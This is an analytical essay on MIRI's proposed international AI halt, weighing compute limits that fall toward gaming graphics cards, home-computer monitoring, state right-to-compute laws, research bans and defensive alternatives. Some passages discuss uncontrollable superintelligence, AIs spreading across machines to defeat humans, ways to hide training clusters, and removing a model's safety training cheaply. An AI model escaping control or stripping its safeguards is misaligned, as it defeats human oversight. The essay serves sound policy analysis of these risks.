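Advocates of a "right to compute" also argue that the possibility of misuse doesn't justify restricting a tool. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute makes this case in the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025). Barkley compares computers to the abacus and the slide rule as aids to human thought, wants the law to punish harmful conduct such as fraud and harassment, and criticizes regulation based on compute thresholds as arbitrary. Barkley was writing about American AI regulation, not MIRI's proposal.

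Punishing people after they cause harm makes sense for most crimes. It fails if the harm is human extinction, because nobody would be left to punish the offender or benefit from the deterrent. A government that took this risk seriously would have to act before anyone trained a model that could cause it. The disagreement is mostly about how likely such a catastrophe is and whether a home computer could cause it.

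A training limit would at first still allow small experiments. Patel and Han's runs used up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would take an RTX 5090 about 33 hours at the speed assumed in the worked calculation. If the limit fell threefold each year, it would drop from a year of training on one card to a run of that size in about five years. At tenfold a year, it would take about two and a half years. After that, students could break the law by repeating ordinary published research.

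The draft would require countries to stop people from teaching or publishing prohibited research, which raises a separate problem. Most work on specific applications, such as medicine, would remain unrestricted. Scher and colleagues cite the precedent of US nuclear law, which treats some information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen with no access to government files.

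That precedent has an uncertain legal basis. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing what it called the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the law violated freedom of speech, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the question is unresolved. Even a ruling for the government might not have settled the question for AI, since courts could treat research on training methods differently from bomb design.

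### Selective enforcement

If officials could inspect only a small share of home computers, they would have to choose whose to inspect. A rule that applied to millions of people would give them an excuse to search almost anyone, including journalists and political opponents. Even honest officials might concentrate on programmers and foreign students because those groups seemed more likely to train a model.

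The draft could make this problem worse if governments applied its definitions to individuals. It defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and it presumes that any unauthorized AI development above the training limits aims to create it. Under a law with the same presumption, a hobbyist who exceeded the limit by miscounting the operations in a training run could be accused of trying to build AI capable of destroying humanity.

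Scher and colleagues write that penalties for prohibited research may need to be severe, and suggest that countries consider treating deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as crimes against humanity.

Some government computers might get more privacy than people's homes. The draft allows lighter physical inspection of sensitive sites, such as military data centers, with more automated checks to compensate. Scher and colleagues admit that other countries might see this different treatment as unfair. The head of the Coalition Technical Body could also exempt activities considered safe, such as work on medical technology, unless a member of the Executive Council objected. This flexibility would be useful, but it would also let well-connected organizations ask for exemptions that ordinary people could not get.

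A numerical limit offers some protection against abuse, because officials cannot stretch it as easily as a vaguely worded offense. Nobody would break it by accident on a gaming card, because that would take a year of training day and night. Governments could also choose computers for inspection at random, publish the results and give people a warning for a first violation.

But a limit a hundred times lower would equal less than four days of training on the same card, so a hobbyist could exceed it by leaving a program running over a long weekend. The definition of AI would also matter more at that limit. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition may be too broad, and want to clarify that it excludes obviously safe programs such as spellcheckers.

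### Power over the monitoring system

Whoever ran the monitoring would learn a lot about how people used their computers, and might be able to turn those computers off. The draft lists remote deactivation as one possible tool for monitored data centers. It would let the Executive Council disable chips if inspectors could not verify how people were using them. If home computers had the same mechanism, the United States and China could together disable machines in countries that had no vote on the council.

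A government could also misuse the system against its own citizens. Each country would enforce the rules at home, so a government that already censored the internet would have a new reason to install monitoring equipment in people's computers. The American and Chinese vetoes would not prevent this, because they apply to the council's decisions, not to what police do inside a member country. The halt might last for decades, and the system would eventually pass to leaders nobody had in mind when they agreed to build it.

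Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their plan, including centralizing chips, monitoring training and tracking researchers. They reply that continued AI development is a greater threat to freedom. If a company built a superintelligence that reliably obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people could gain power that nobody else could challenge. A halt would give societies time to decide how to govern the technology. They suggest reducing the risk of abuse through shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency. They also note that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans.

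This is a reasonable defense of monitoring data centers during a halt, but a weaker one of monitoring homes, because the halt might prevent superintelligence without home monitoring. Monitoring homes would be justified only if home computers could realistically produce a model dangerous enough to defeat the purpose of the halt. People who already object to government surveillance are also unlikely to find its existence reassuring.

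Dividing control among several organizations could help, but they would need to be independent of one another. The two agencies that shared the Clipper chip's keys both belonged to the same government.

### How a home-training ban would fare in Montana

Montana's Right to Compute Act, which became law in April 2025, turned two of these objections, about property and expression, into a legal test. Barkley describes the act as the first of its kind in the world. The Montana Code Annotated's *Legislative findings* (2025) trace the right to own and use computers to the state constitution's protections for property and free expression.

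Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), any government restriction on people's ability to own or use computational resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest." This resembles strict scrutiny, the most demanding test that US courts apply to laws restricting fundamental rights. The code's *Definitions* (2025) define "computational resources" broadly enough to include almost any hardware or software, so a gaming card would clearly qualify.

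Suppose Montana banned home training of AI models above a falling compute limit, and the owner of a graphics card challenged the ban in court. The state might argue that the act protects only lawful purposes and that the ban had made this training unlawful. A court would probably reject that argument, because the state could then avoid the test for any restriction by making the restricted activity a crime.

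The state would have a better argument from the definition of a government action, which covers restrictions on the "common or intended use" of a resource. Most people buy gaming cards to play games, and few would train a model on one for a year. The owner could answer that Nvidia advertises the cards' AI performance, so training is an intended use even if uncommon. A ban on owning the cards would also restrict games, so it would fall under the act in any case.

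The state would next have to show a compelling interest, which the act defines as an interest "of the highest order in protecting the public." The act's examples include fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances from data centers, but not catastrophic AI. The list is not exhaustive, though, and preventing human extinction would surely qualify if the court accepted that the risk was real. The state could cite a 2023 survey, mentioned by Scher and colleagues, in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more. But the survey was about advanced AI in general, and the court would also want evidence that someone could create the danger on a home computer.

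Proving that the ban was necessary would probably be harder. Under the act, an interest is compelling only if no less restrictive measure could achieve it. Early in a halt, monitoring data centers and chip factories might be enough. Once a single card could train a dangerous model, that would no longer be enough, and the case for regulating homes would be stronger. But a ban in Montana alone would do little to prevent a global catastrophe, because people could train the same model in Idaho. The state would have to show that its ban was part of a much wider system.

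The result would also depend on how the state enforced the limit:

| Measure in Montana | Who it would affect | Main difficulty in court |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above the limit | People who train large models | Proving that a state ban is necessary |
| Register of fast cards | Everyone who owns one | Showing that checks on bulk buyers would not be enough |
| Monitoring of every card | Everyone who uses one | Justifying constant checks on lawful use |
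| Ban on owning fast cards | Everyone who owns one | Justifying the loss of games and other lawful uses |

A ban on training is the most narrowly tailored of these measures because it leaves all other uses alone. It is also the hardest to enforce without looking inside people's computers. A ban on ownership would need less monitoring, but it would punish many people who never intended to train a model. Montana would therefore struggle to find a measure that was both narrow enough to satisfy the court and effective enough to enforce a halt.

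Every cut in the limit could bring a new challenge. Evidence that justified a limit of one card-year would not automatically justify a limit ten times lower, so the state would need to show that training methods had improved enough to make the cut necessary.

None of this would prevent a federal ban. The act defines a government entity as a state or local body, and under the Montana Code Annotated's *Preemption by federal law* (2025), nothing in the act overrides federal law. The United States would almost certainly carry out an international halt through federal legislation, which opponents would have to challenge under the US Constitution. Montana's act could still matter if federal officials wanted help from local police, because a state or local rule providing that help might have to pass the test.

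### New Hampshire and Ohio

New Hampshire considered a more strongly worded constitutional amendment, under which individuals' right to use computation resources "shall not be infringed," without Montana's exception for compelling interests. A House committee voted 17–0 against it in November 2025, and the full House rejected it by voice vote on January 7, 2026, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relating to the right to compute* (2025).

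Legislators introduced a separate bill the same day. The House passed it in March, but the Senate sent it for further study in May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026).

Ohio's bill is closer to Montana's act. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a public policy research organization, testified for the bill in February 2026 (*R Street Testimony in Support of OH House Bill 392*). A House committee approved an amended version on June 10, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025). As of August, the full House had not yet passed it (Ohio House, *House Bill 392*).

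The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would protect developing computational resources as well as using and possessing them. Since the bill counts AI systems as computational resources, it would cover training more clearly than Montana's act does. But it would bind only state agencies and local governments, so a city or police department that restricted home training would have to satisfy the test. The bill exempts the legislature, which could ban home training without meeting that test.

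## MIRI's answer: restrict research and act early

MIRI's researchers want to keep the limit from falling to the level of home computers. The limit falls because training methods improve, so they would restrict research into better methods. They also want the halt to begin early, while training a dangerous model still takes a large data center.

If the research restrictions worked well, they could keep the compute limit from reaching home computers for decades. Their greatest weakness is AI that can do research itself, because once people could run such a system at home, enforcing a research ban would mean monitoring home computers after all.

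### MIRI's position on home computers

Scher and colleagues consider monitoring home computers morally undesirable, and they want to restrict research partly to keep those computers from becoming dangerous. They call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea" but see no other way to prevent superintelligence. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts a limit on how many AI chips a person may own, then adds, "We also advocate a research ban."

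Scher and colleagues thus concede that a compute limit cannot last by itself. They believe their agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025, but they warn that further advances in AI could weaken it. If the agreement began to fail, they write, world leaders might have to weigh the risk of a secret project building superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

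Steady progress gives officials some warning, but Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps, such as the Transformer, which by one estimate cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. After another jump of that size, officials would have to cut the limit sevenfold at once. A third worry is that someone could develop a different approach to AI that needs far less compute than today's methods, so the limits might not stop it at all. People learn from much less data than current models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods are possible.

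### What the restrictions would cover

The draft restricts four kinds of research, each of which could bring the limits closer to home computers:

| Restricted research | What could happen if it continued |
|---|---|
| Methods that make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or dramatically cheaper to train | Officials have to lower the training limit |
| Methods for training across many sites or evading the limits | Officials have to lower the cluster limit |
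| Better ways to manufacture AI chips | Untracked chips become easier to make |
| Faster or more efficient AI chips | Small, hidden clusters can do more training |

An international Research Controls division would sort this work into "controlled" research, which could continue under monitoring, and "prohibited" research, which would have to stop. Officials would also keep a list of approved techniques, and training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only those, so a company that secretly found a better method could not use it in a large, legal run.

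The treaty text on the *If Anyone Builds It* website is stricter. *Article VIII* covers any improvement in the efficiency of developing or using AI, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. It also lists "training methods optimized for use on widely available or consumer hardware," which would probably include LLMQ, the openly published program for training language models on gaming cards.

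The draft's narrower wording would interfere less with ordinary research, but it could miss the gradual progress that worries its authors. Ten improvements of 12% each would make training about three times as efficient. Since none of them is dramatic alone, officials would have to judge each one partly by what it might lead to when combined with others.

Better data is another difficulty, since Patel and Han found that it accounted for most of the recent gains in small training runs. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects that officials would struggle to define and detect improvements in data. They might limit how much of the training data could be generated by AI, which models could generate it, or what subjects it could cover. Scher and Barnett leave open exactly which research governments should restrict.

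### How governments would enforce them

Under the draft, an agency in each country would keep in touch with researchers working near the boundary and penalize those who crossed it. Researchers who made a prohibited discovery by accident could report it securely. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, possibly with someone from the researcher's own government present. They could also track where those people worked and place auditors in high-risk organizations. *Article IX* on the *If Anyone Builds It* site calls for tracking researchers' whereabouts as well as their jobs.

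Scher lists 28 possible measures. At a known AI company, an AI system could screen code, experiment logs and documents, and show inspectors only suspected violations. High-risk researchers might have to work in secure rooms without their phones. To find secret projects, governments could run sting operations or pay whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher thinks automated monitoring would be the best way to check known companies, while whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be the best way to find secret projects.

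Monitoring chips would help less, because early experiments need few chips. Scher cites Barnett's study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models of their time. Developers came up with about half of those innovations using less than the equivalent of eight H100s, or about 10²¹ FLOP in total. Eight H100s is half the draft's cluster limit, and 10²¹ FLOP is a tenth of its reporting threshold, so someone could do prohibited research on hardware the draft lets people keep in private. One RTX 5090 could perform 10²¹ operations in about four and a half months. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s.

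Researchers need more compute to check that an idea works at scale, which makes them easier to find. But this helps less as the limit approaches the computing power of a home computer and small runs become the ones that matter.

Scher expects the law itself to prevent much of the research, since most people and companies would stop if the work became illegal and investors withdrew. Scher informally guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level.

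The formula from the worked calculation gives a rough estimate of how much time that could gain. The table assumes that effort falls to 10% and gaming cards get no faster. The third column assumes that progress slows in proportion to effort. The last assumes that it slows only with the square root of effort, because a smaller field would duplicate less work.

| Yearly improvement before the halt | Years until the limit reaches one RTX 5090, no restrictions | Progress proportional to effort | Progress follows the square root of effort |
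|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 5.4 | 54 | 17 |
| 10× | 2.6 | 26 | 8 |
| 60× | 1.4 | 14 | 5 |

Even imperfect restrictions could therefore gain many years. But Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, and only some of these combinations would keep the limit away from gaming computers for that long. A single breakthrough could also shorten the time gained by any of them.

### How many people can advance the frontier

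Governments could not interview every programmer in the world, so the plan works best if few people can make important discoveries. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that probably hundreds of them are critical. David Luan, who led an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge compute budget to develop a frontier model.

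Other ways of counting give much larger numbers. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues estimate that millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate for monitoring.

Governments could probably keep track of that many people. But the smallest figures are for people who can build the largest models, and that skill matters less as the limit falls. A researcher who finds a way to train a small model with less compute may never have managed a large training run. Scher expects researchers with few resources to make slow progress, if any, unless they find a new approach to AI, but Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with ordinary hardware might be enough to develop one.

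A small group of experts is also an advantage only until their knowledge spreads outside the group. Using a published method takes much less skill than discovering it, so even perfect tracking of the people who discovered it would not help after a leak.

### Secret state programs

A government could sign the agreement and continue the research in secret. Barnett points out that states unwilling to open military data centers to inspectors may also refuse access to classified research programs. Even a government with no such program would have trouble proving that it had none.

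Because there are few experts, rivals might notice a secret research program if leading researchers disappeared from public life. Other signs would be harder to spot, because data centers and chips are the only part of AI research that takes up much physical space, and a research program needs far fewer chips than a large training run.

Inspections might not settle a dispute between the United States and China. The Executive Council must approve them unanimously, so either country could block one on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse such inspections, but Scher notes that no country has ever requested one. The two countries would rely heavily on their own spies and on defectors.

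The list of approved techniques would limit what a secret program could achieve. Inspectors could check large training runs for unfamiliar methods, so a government would have to use its discoveries in hidden data centers. But if a discovery cut the compute needed tenfold, the government would only have to hide a data center a tenth of the size. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem for a research ban.

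### Researchers who move abroad

Barnett warns that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. The draft deals with some of the simpler ways around national laws. If a company in one country paid someone in a second to operate chips in a third, all three governments would have to stop it, provided they had all joined.

A country outside the agreement would need to attract relatively few people. The paper on DeepSeek-V3 lists 199 authors, about 4% of the 5,000 technical staff at top AI companies. Members would refuse to sell AI chips to such a country and could impose sanctions, which would make it hard to train a large model there. But members would find it much harder to keep out the eight H100s needed for many early experiments.

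Paying researchers to stay could help. After the Cold War, the International Science and Technology Center gave Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work to make them less tempted to sell their skills. Supporting AI researchers this way would be expensive, but a few thousand salaries would cost much less than buying back tens of millions of graphics cards.

### When AI systems do the research

Interviews, job records and whistleblowers depend on people doing the research. In June 2026, Scher wrote that people were still important but expected the balance to shift substantially toward AI within several years. By the time an agreement took effect, AI systems might do much or all of the research. Steady gains in training efficiency come partly from solving optimization problems, and Cunningham and colleagues found that AI models already generally beat people at these. AI could therefore speed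 up those gains before it could run a whole research program.

According to Scher, a secret project needs both experts and compute until AI can do the research. After that it needs only compute, so enforcement could no longer rely on finding the experts. Scher adds that AIs that do research are easy to copy and harder to detect than human experts, especially if the model is small enough to run on consumer hardware.

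Governments might find it easier to monitor AI models doing research in a data center than human researchers. They could screen all of a model's inputs and outputs, or allow chips to run only approved models, and fewer people would object than if officials did the same to human scientists. But these checks work only on monitored chips. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so Scher concludes that governments could be confident only if they monitored virtually every cluster capable of running it. If the model could run on a gaming card, they would have to monitor home computers too.

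Scher would first try to prevent anyone from creating a model that can automate the research. Officials might, for example, cap code at 5% of a model's training data and reject models that scored too well on tests of AI research. If a model that could do this research already existed, they would try to stop its weights from spreading. But testers cannot yet prove that a model lacks an ability, and Scher doubts that corporate security could keep a well-resourced government from stealing the weights.

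A halt that began after companies had trained models capable of AI research would have to restrict how people used those models, which conflicts with the draft's promise that people could keep using existing ones. Such restrictions might be impossible to enforce if someone had already published the weights.

A single home computer would probably be too slow for rapid research. But if thousands of people independently ran AI researchers at home and one person published a better training method, officials would have to lower the limit for everyone.

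### The case for acting early

Barnett rates how hard it would be to reverse each development that could make a halt fail. Progress in training methods is "almost impossible" to reverse, as is the release of a dangerous model. But Barnett rates some political obstacles as reversible, including the influence of AI companies and states' refusal to accept inspections. Governments that wait for better politics may therefore let the almost irreversible problems get worse.

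Delaying the halt would matter even if research restrictions worked perfectly, because they could only freeze training methods at the level reached when the halt began. The draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP equals about 380 card-years, where one card-year is the computing an RTX 5090 can do in a year. If methods improved 3× a year during a two-year delay, officials would have to set the first limit at about 42 card-years to keep the same abilities out of reach. At 10× a year, they would have to set it below four card-years and enforce it on small groups of gaming cards almost from the first day.

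Part of this loss has already happened. Scher and colleagues set the limit low enough to leave a buffer against better training methods, and more than a year of progress has since used up part of that buffer. AI chips have also continued to spread, and any new model could be the first to require controls on inference.

Barnett adds that nobody knows where the points of no return are, so governments might discover that they had waited too long only after passing one. This uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but governments cannot use it to decide when a halt would do more good than harm, because it would have supported a halt ten years ago too. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up some of the benefits of more advanced AI.

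The steps Barnett recommends for now are much milder. Governments would track AI chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, develop monitoring technology, follow what AI companies' models can do, and begin talks between the United States and China. These steps would make a later halt easier, but they would not slow research on training methods, which Barnett rates as almost impossible to reverse. MIRI's path to an agreement has a similar gap, because it begins with tracking and sharing information and adds binding restrictions on research only near the end.

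Scher suggests some measures that could start sooner. AI companies could guard their training methods and data more closely, and national laws could delay the development of AI that automates research. Companies already have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret, though Scher warns that many of these secrets are small ideas that are hard to protect.

### Monitoring researchers instead of computers

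Under MIRI's proposal, governments would monitor researchers instead of everyone's computers. They would watch perhaps tens of thousands of people rather than the owners of tens of millions of graphics cards. Most owners of gaming computers would notice nothing.

The people being watched would lose much more privacy than someone whose graphics card reported its total operations. Officials could question them about their ideas, read their code and follow their careers, even after they left the field. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. This risk is high for monitoring software on researchers' computers and low for a whistleblower channel.

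Officials could still search some homes. Scher's list includes international warrants to search suspects' property, files and computers. This is closer to ordinary police work than to monitoring every graphics card, because officials would need evidence against a particular person and might need approval from an international judge. Someone who objects to mass surveillance could reasonably accept these searches.

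Mistakes in restricting research would be harder to correct, however. Inspectors can still find a hidden cluster they missed and remove the chips, but nobody can take back a missed discovery once someone publishes it.

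## The alternative: leave personal computers out and prepare

Some researchers would exempt home computers from compute controls even after those computers became powerful enough to train risky models. They would regulate data centers, accept that dangerous abilities will eventually spread, and use the time until then to build defenses.

This approach could work against hackers and perhaps against people who want biological weapons, because defenders can fix software and restrict laboratory supplies. It would be much less useful against a superintelligent AI that nobody could control.

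### Why stop at data centers

An early statement of this view is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which has 19 authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI. It argues that governments should regulate data-center AI chips and exclude consumer hardware as far as possible. One reason is privacy. Another is that data-center AI chips are rare enough to regulate without affecting most people. In 2022 they made up less than 1% of the most advanced chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

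Home computers were also far too slow to train frontier models. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take one RTX 5090 about 38,000 years. Renting enough computing power for that run in early 2024 cost at least $100 million, more than any individual or university laboratory would spend.

Gaming cards make the line between AI chips and personal computers less clear. AI chips are typically tens to thousands of times faster at AI work than an ordinary computer's main processor, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. But the H100, an AI chip, is only about 2.4 times as fast as the RTX 5090, a gaming card, by the score used in export controls. Sastry and colleagues warned that people might one day train models by linking many gaming cards, and Luo's team has since trained a small model on 96 of them. Sastry and colleagues suggest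 that if such training became dangerous, governments might have to rely more on measures other than compute controls.

If officials exempted personal computers but kept lowering the limit for data centers, the limit would eventually drop below what a gaming computer can do in a year. A hobbyist could then legally carry out a larger training run than a company.

Sastry and colleagues call hardware outside the rules "ungovernable" compute, and they expect people to be able to do more and more risky things with it. Compute controls may therefore affect when dangerous abilities become widely available and who gets them, but not whether they spread. In the meantime, society would have to use the more powerful, regulated computers to develop defenses.

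Another of their principles could conflict with the exemption. They would use preventive controls only where they are justified, such as for harms so large that nobody could pay for the damage afterwards. If a home computer could cause a catastrophe, that would be a reason to control it under this principle.

### How dangerous abilities spread

Defenders can prepare only if they learn about a danger before most people can create it. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain why defenders might learn of it first. Pilz and Heim also worked on the 2024 paper, so the two papers are not independent support for this idea.

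In their model, a developer spends i dollars on computing power and gets an AI model with performance p:

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

The function fₕ gives the number of operations the money buys, and fₐ gives the performance that training methods can get from those operations. Both improve over time, which has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance gets cheaper. For example, training a program to recognize images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that the same money buys a better model.

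Suppose a large company, a smaller company and an individual each keep their spending constant. The large company is the first to train a model with some dangerous ability. Cheaper chips and better methods later allow the smaller company, and then the individual, to train a model with the same ability. By then the large company has much better models, which it could use for defense. In practice, leading companies have also increased their spending and kept many methods secret, which widens their lead.

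A halt with a falling limit would remove much of this lead. Officials would cancel the performance effect in data centers by lowering the limit so that better methods did not produce more capable models. But home computers would be exempt, so models trained on them would keep improving and could catch up with the best permitted ones unless research restrictions stopped methods from improving.

Defenders could still run many more copies of their models. Pilz and colleagues consider this a substantial advantage even when the models are hardly better than the attackers'. But a government that wants defenders to keep better models than attackers have must let some AI development continue.

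### How much time defenders would have

Defenders would have years to prepare for home training, but perhaps only months if someone published a dangerous model. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. If methods improved 3× a year, the formula in the worked calculation implies that one RTX 5090 could start a year-long run to train an equally capable model 9.6 years later. The wait before starting would be 4.6 years at 10× a year and 2.6 years at 60×.

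If developers published their models, people could run one with that ability at home much sooner, perhaps within 6 to 12 months by Epoch AI's estimates for gaming cards. Pilz and colleagues therefore want developers to give responsible researchers controlled access to advanced models instead of publishing the parameters.

Safeguards built into a published model would gain little time. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and one GPU. Such retraining is cheap because it typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for the original training, Ansari notes. A government that left home computers alone would therefore have more reason to stop companies from publishing dangerous models.

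### Hackers and biological weapons

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that if AI systems skilled in hacking and virology become widespread, rogue actors will find it easier to cause a catastrophe. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* supports openness, arguing that open-weight models encourage innovation and help prevent concentrated power, but it also says societies need strong defenses against their misuse.

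Companies with leading models can defend against hackers by finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models find them. Going by AISI's tests, they might have 4 to 7 months before open models catch up. But a fix takes time to reach users, and attackers can exploit the flaw before then, as Epoch AI found with GLM-5.3 and Firefox. Faster defense might require AI systems that can enter sensitive networks and act without waiting for human approval, which Pilz and colleagues warn would bring new risks.

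A compute limit is poorly suited to biological models because specialized models can need far less computation than general ones. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only 10²⁰ FLOP. One RTX 5090 could do that much in about two weeks. Pilz and colleagues think tools like AlphaFold could play a crucial role in developing a weapon.

To prevent a training run of that size, officials would need a limit 10,000 times lower than the one in MIRI's draft. A 2023 US executive order set a lower reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequences, at 10²³ FLOP instead of 10²⁶, but even that was a thousand times too high to cover a run of 10²⁰ FLOP.

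Someone who designs a dangerous virus on a computer still has to make it. Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures apply to suppliers and their customers, so governments would not have to monitor everyone who owns a computer. They would also work whether the design came from a home computer, a data center or a human expert.

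Such measures could still fail if one supplier skipped the checks, and better AI might not make up for the failure. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. Some defenses would also invade privacy. For example, a system that protects people from manipulation by AI might have to monitor their private messages.

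### An AI that nobody can control

MIRI's main concern is an AI that causes a catastrophe even if its developer means no harm. MIRI (2026) considers catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone, anywhere builds a superhuman AI with present methods. Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a chapter titled "We'd Lose," and its online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*, describes trying to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AIs as "a dicey affair."

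Using AI for defense makes sense only if the defenders can control it. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, defenders cannot safely build one, and any weaker AI they use would face a far more capable opponent. Screening DNA orders would block one method of attack, but a superintelligence might find another that nobody had prepared for.

Pilz and colleagues accept much of this argument. They write that uncontrollable models would be hard to use for defense, and that the ability to create them would keep spreading even if the leading companies recognized the danger and refused to deploy their own. In that case, they conclude, compute oversight and defenses may both be inadequate, and governments may need moratoria on specific areas of research, which is close to MIRI's position.

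The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which danger governments should plan for. Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* quotes AISI's warning about "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems." But AISI described this as a worst case, whereas MIRI expects catastrophe by default. MIRI thinks the only path without an unacceptable risk is to build the ability to halt AI development and then probably halt it for a long time. Barnett acknowledges that measures such as comprehensive monitoring are less useful to governments willing to accept much less certainty, and therefore less safety.

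Defenders would have a better chance against an uncontrolled AI of roughly human ability. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that such AIs could still defeat humans if they worked together and had greater numbers and resources. A gaming computer can run only a few copies of a capable model, so an AI that started on one would first have to spread to many other machines. Defenders might notice it spreading, and they could run far more copies of their own models in data centers.

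The case for exempting home computers is therefore strong while they are far from able to produce a superintelligence. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, so governments that share MIRI's fears could exempt home computers for now but could not safely promise to exempt them forever.

### Shorter and conditional halts

Some people who worry about uncontrollable AI want a more limited halt than MIRI does. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under this proposal, called Plan A, companies would keep developing AI, but slowly and in public.

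Plan A would leave existing home computers alone. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which defends the plan, training one frontier model would take about 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, and nobody could link that many in secret. If production of consumer hardware were on course to double, governments might limit it with tradable permits or require chips that cannot train AI. At current growth rates, production would double by the mid-2030s. The plan would also stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, but officials would not search people's computers for old ones.

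This reasoning allows for growth in hardware but not for better training methods. If methods improved 3× a year, the share of the world's computers needed to train a model of the same ability would fall from 5–10% to 0.02–0.04% in five years. Home users would also learn about the better methods, because Plan A would require companies to publish their research.

Suppose superintelligence would take 10²⁸ FLOP to train in 2030. If the compute needed then fell 3× a year, one RTX 5090 could train it in a year-long run starting 13.8 years later, which would leave enough time to complete the plan by 2040. If it fell 10× a year, the run could start after only 6.6 years, so governments would have to deal with home computers before the plan was finished.

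In their summary of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centers that countries could declare. They add that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the public ones. This is reassuring if the main danger is a secret project winning a race, but less so if any project that reaches a certain level of ability is dangerous, since a slow one could still get there eventually.

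Supporters of Plan A do not expect governments to adopt it until the risks are clearer, which in the scenario happens around 2028 or 2029. Until then, Astral Codex Ten favors low-risk, reversible steps. The Institute for Progress reports that in July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace", or slow down, automated AI research through international coordination.

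Other critics reject strict compute controls altogether. In a 2023 comment on Simon Willison's Weblog, the AI researcher François Chollet called compute caps on AI models "pointless" and compared them to limits on the number of transistors in electronics. He thought governments might need to regulate reckless uses of AI and monopolistic behavior, but not the technology itself.

*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* argues that strict controls could themselves cause a disaster, because whoever controlled the world's AI chips might use that power to create a permanent authoritarian society, which could be worse than extinction. The author, who advised the US government on export controls for AI chips, spent months looking for a way to block only the most dangerous uses without invading everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one. The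 author still accepts some export controls and identity checks on customers.

The essay concludes that severe controls are probably more dangerous than the risks they are meant to prevent, but this is a personal judgment, because the essay gives no estimate of either danger. The argument still gets stronger as a limit falls, because a government would need much more power to enforce the limit in homes than in data centers. It also supports exempting home computers even if defenses don't work well.
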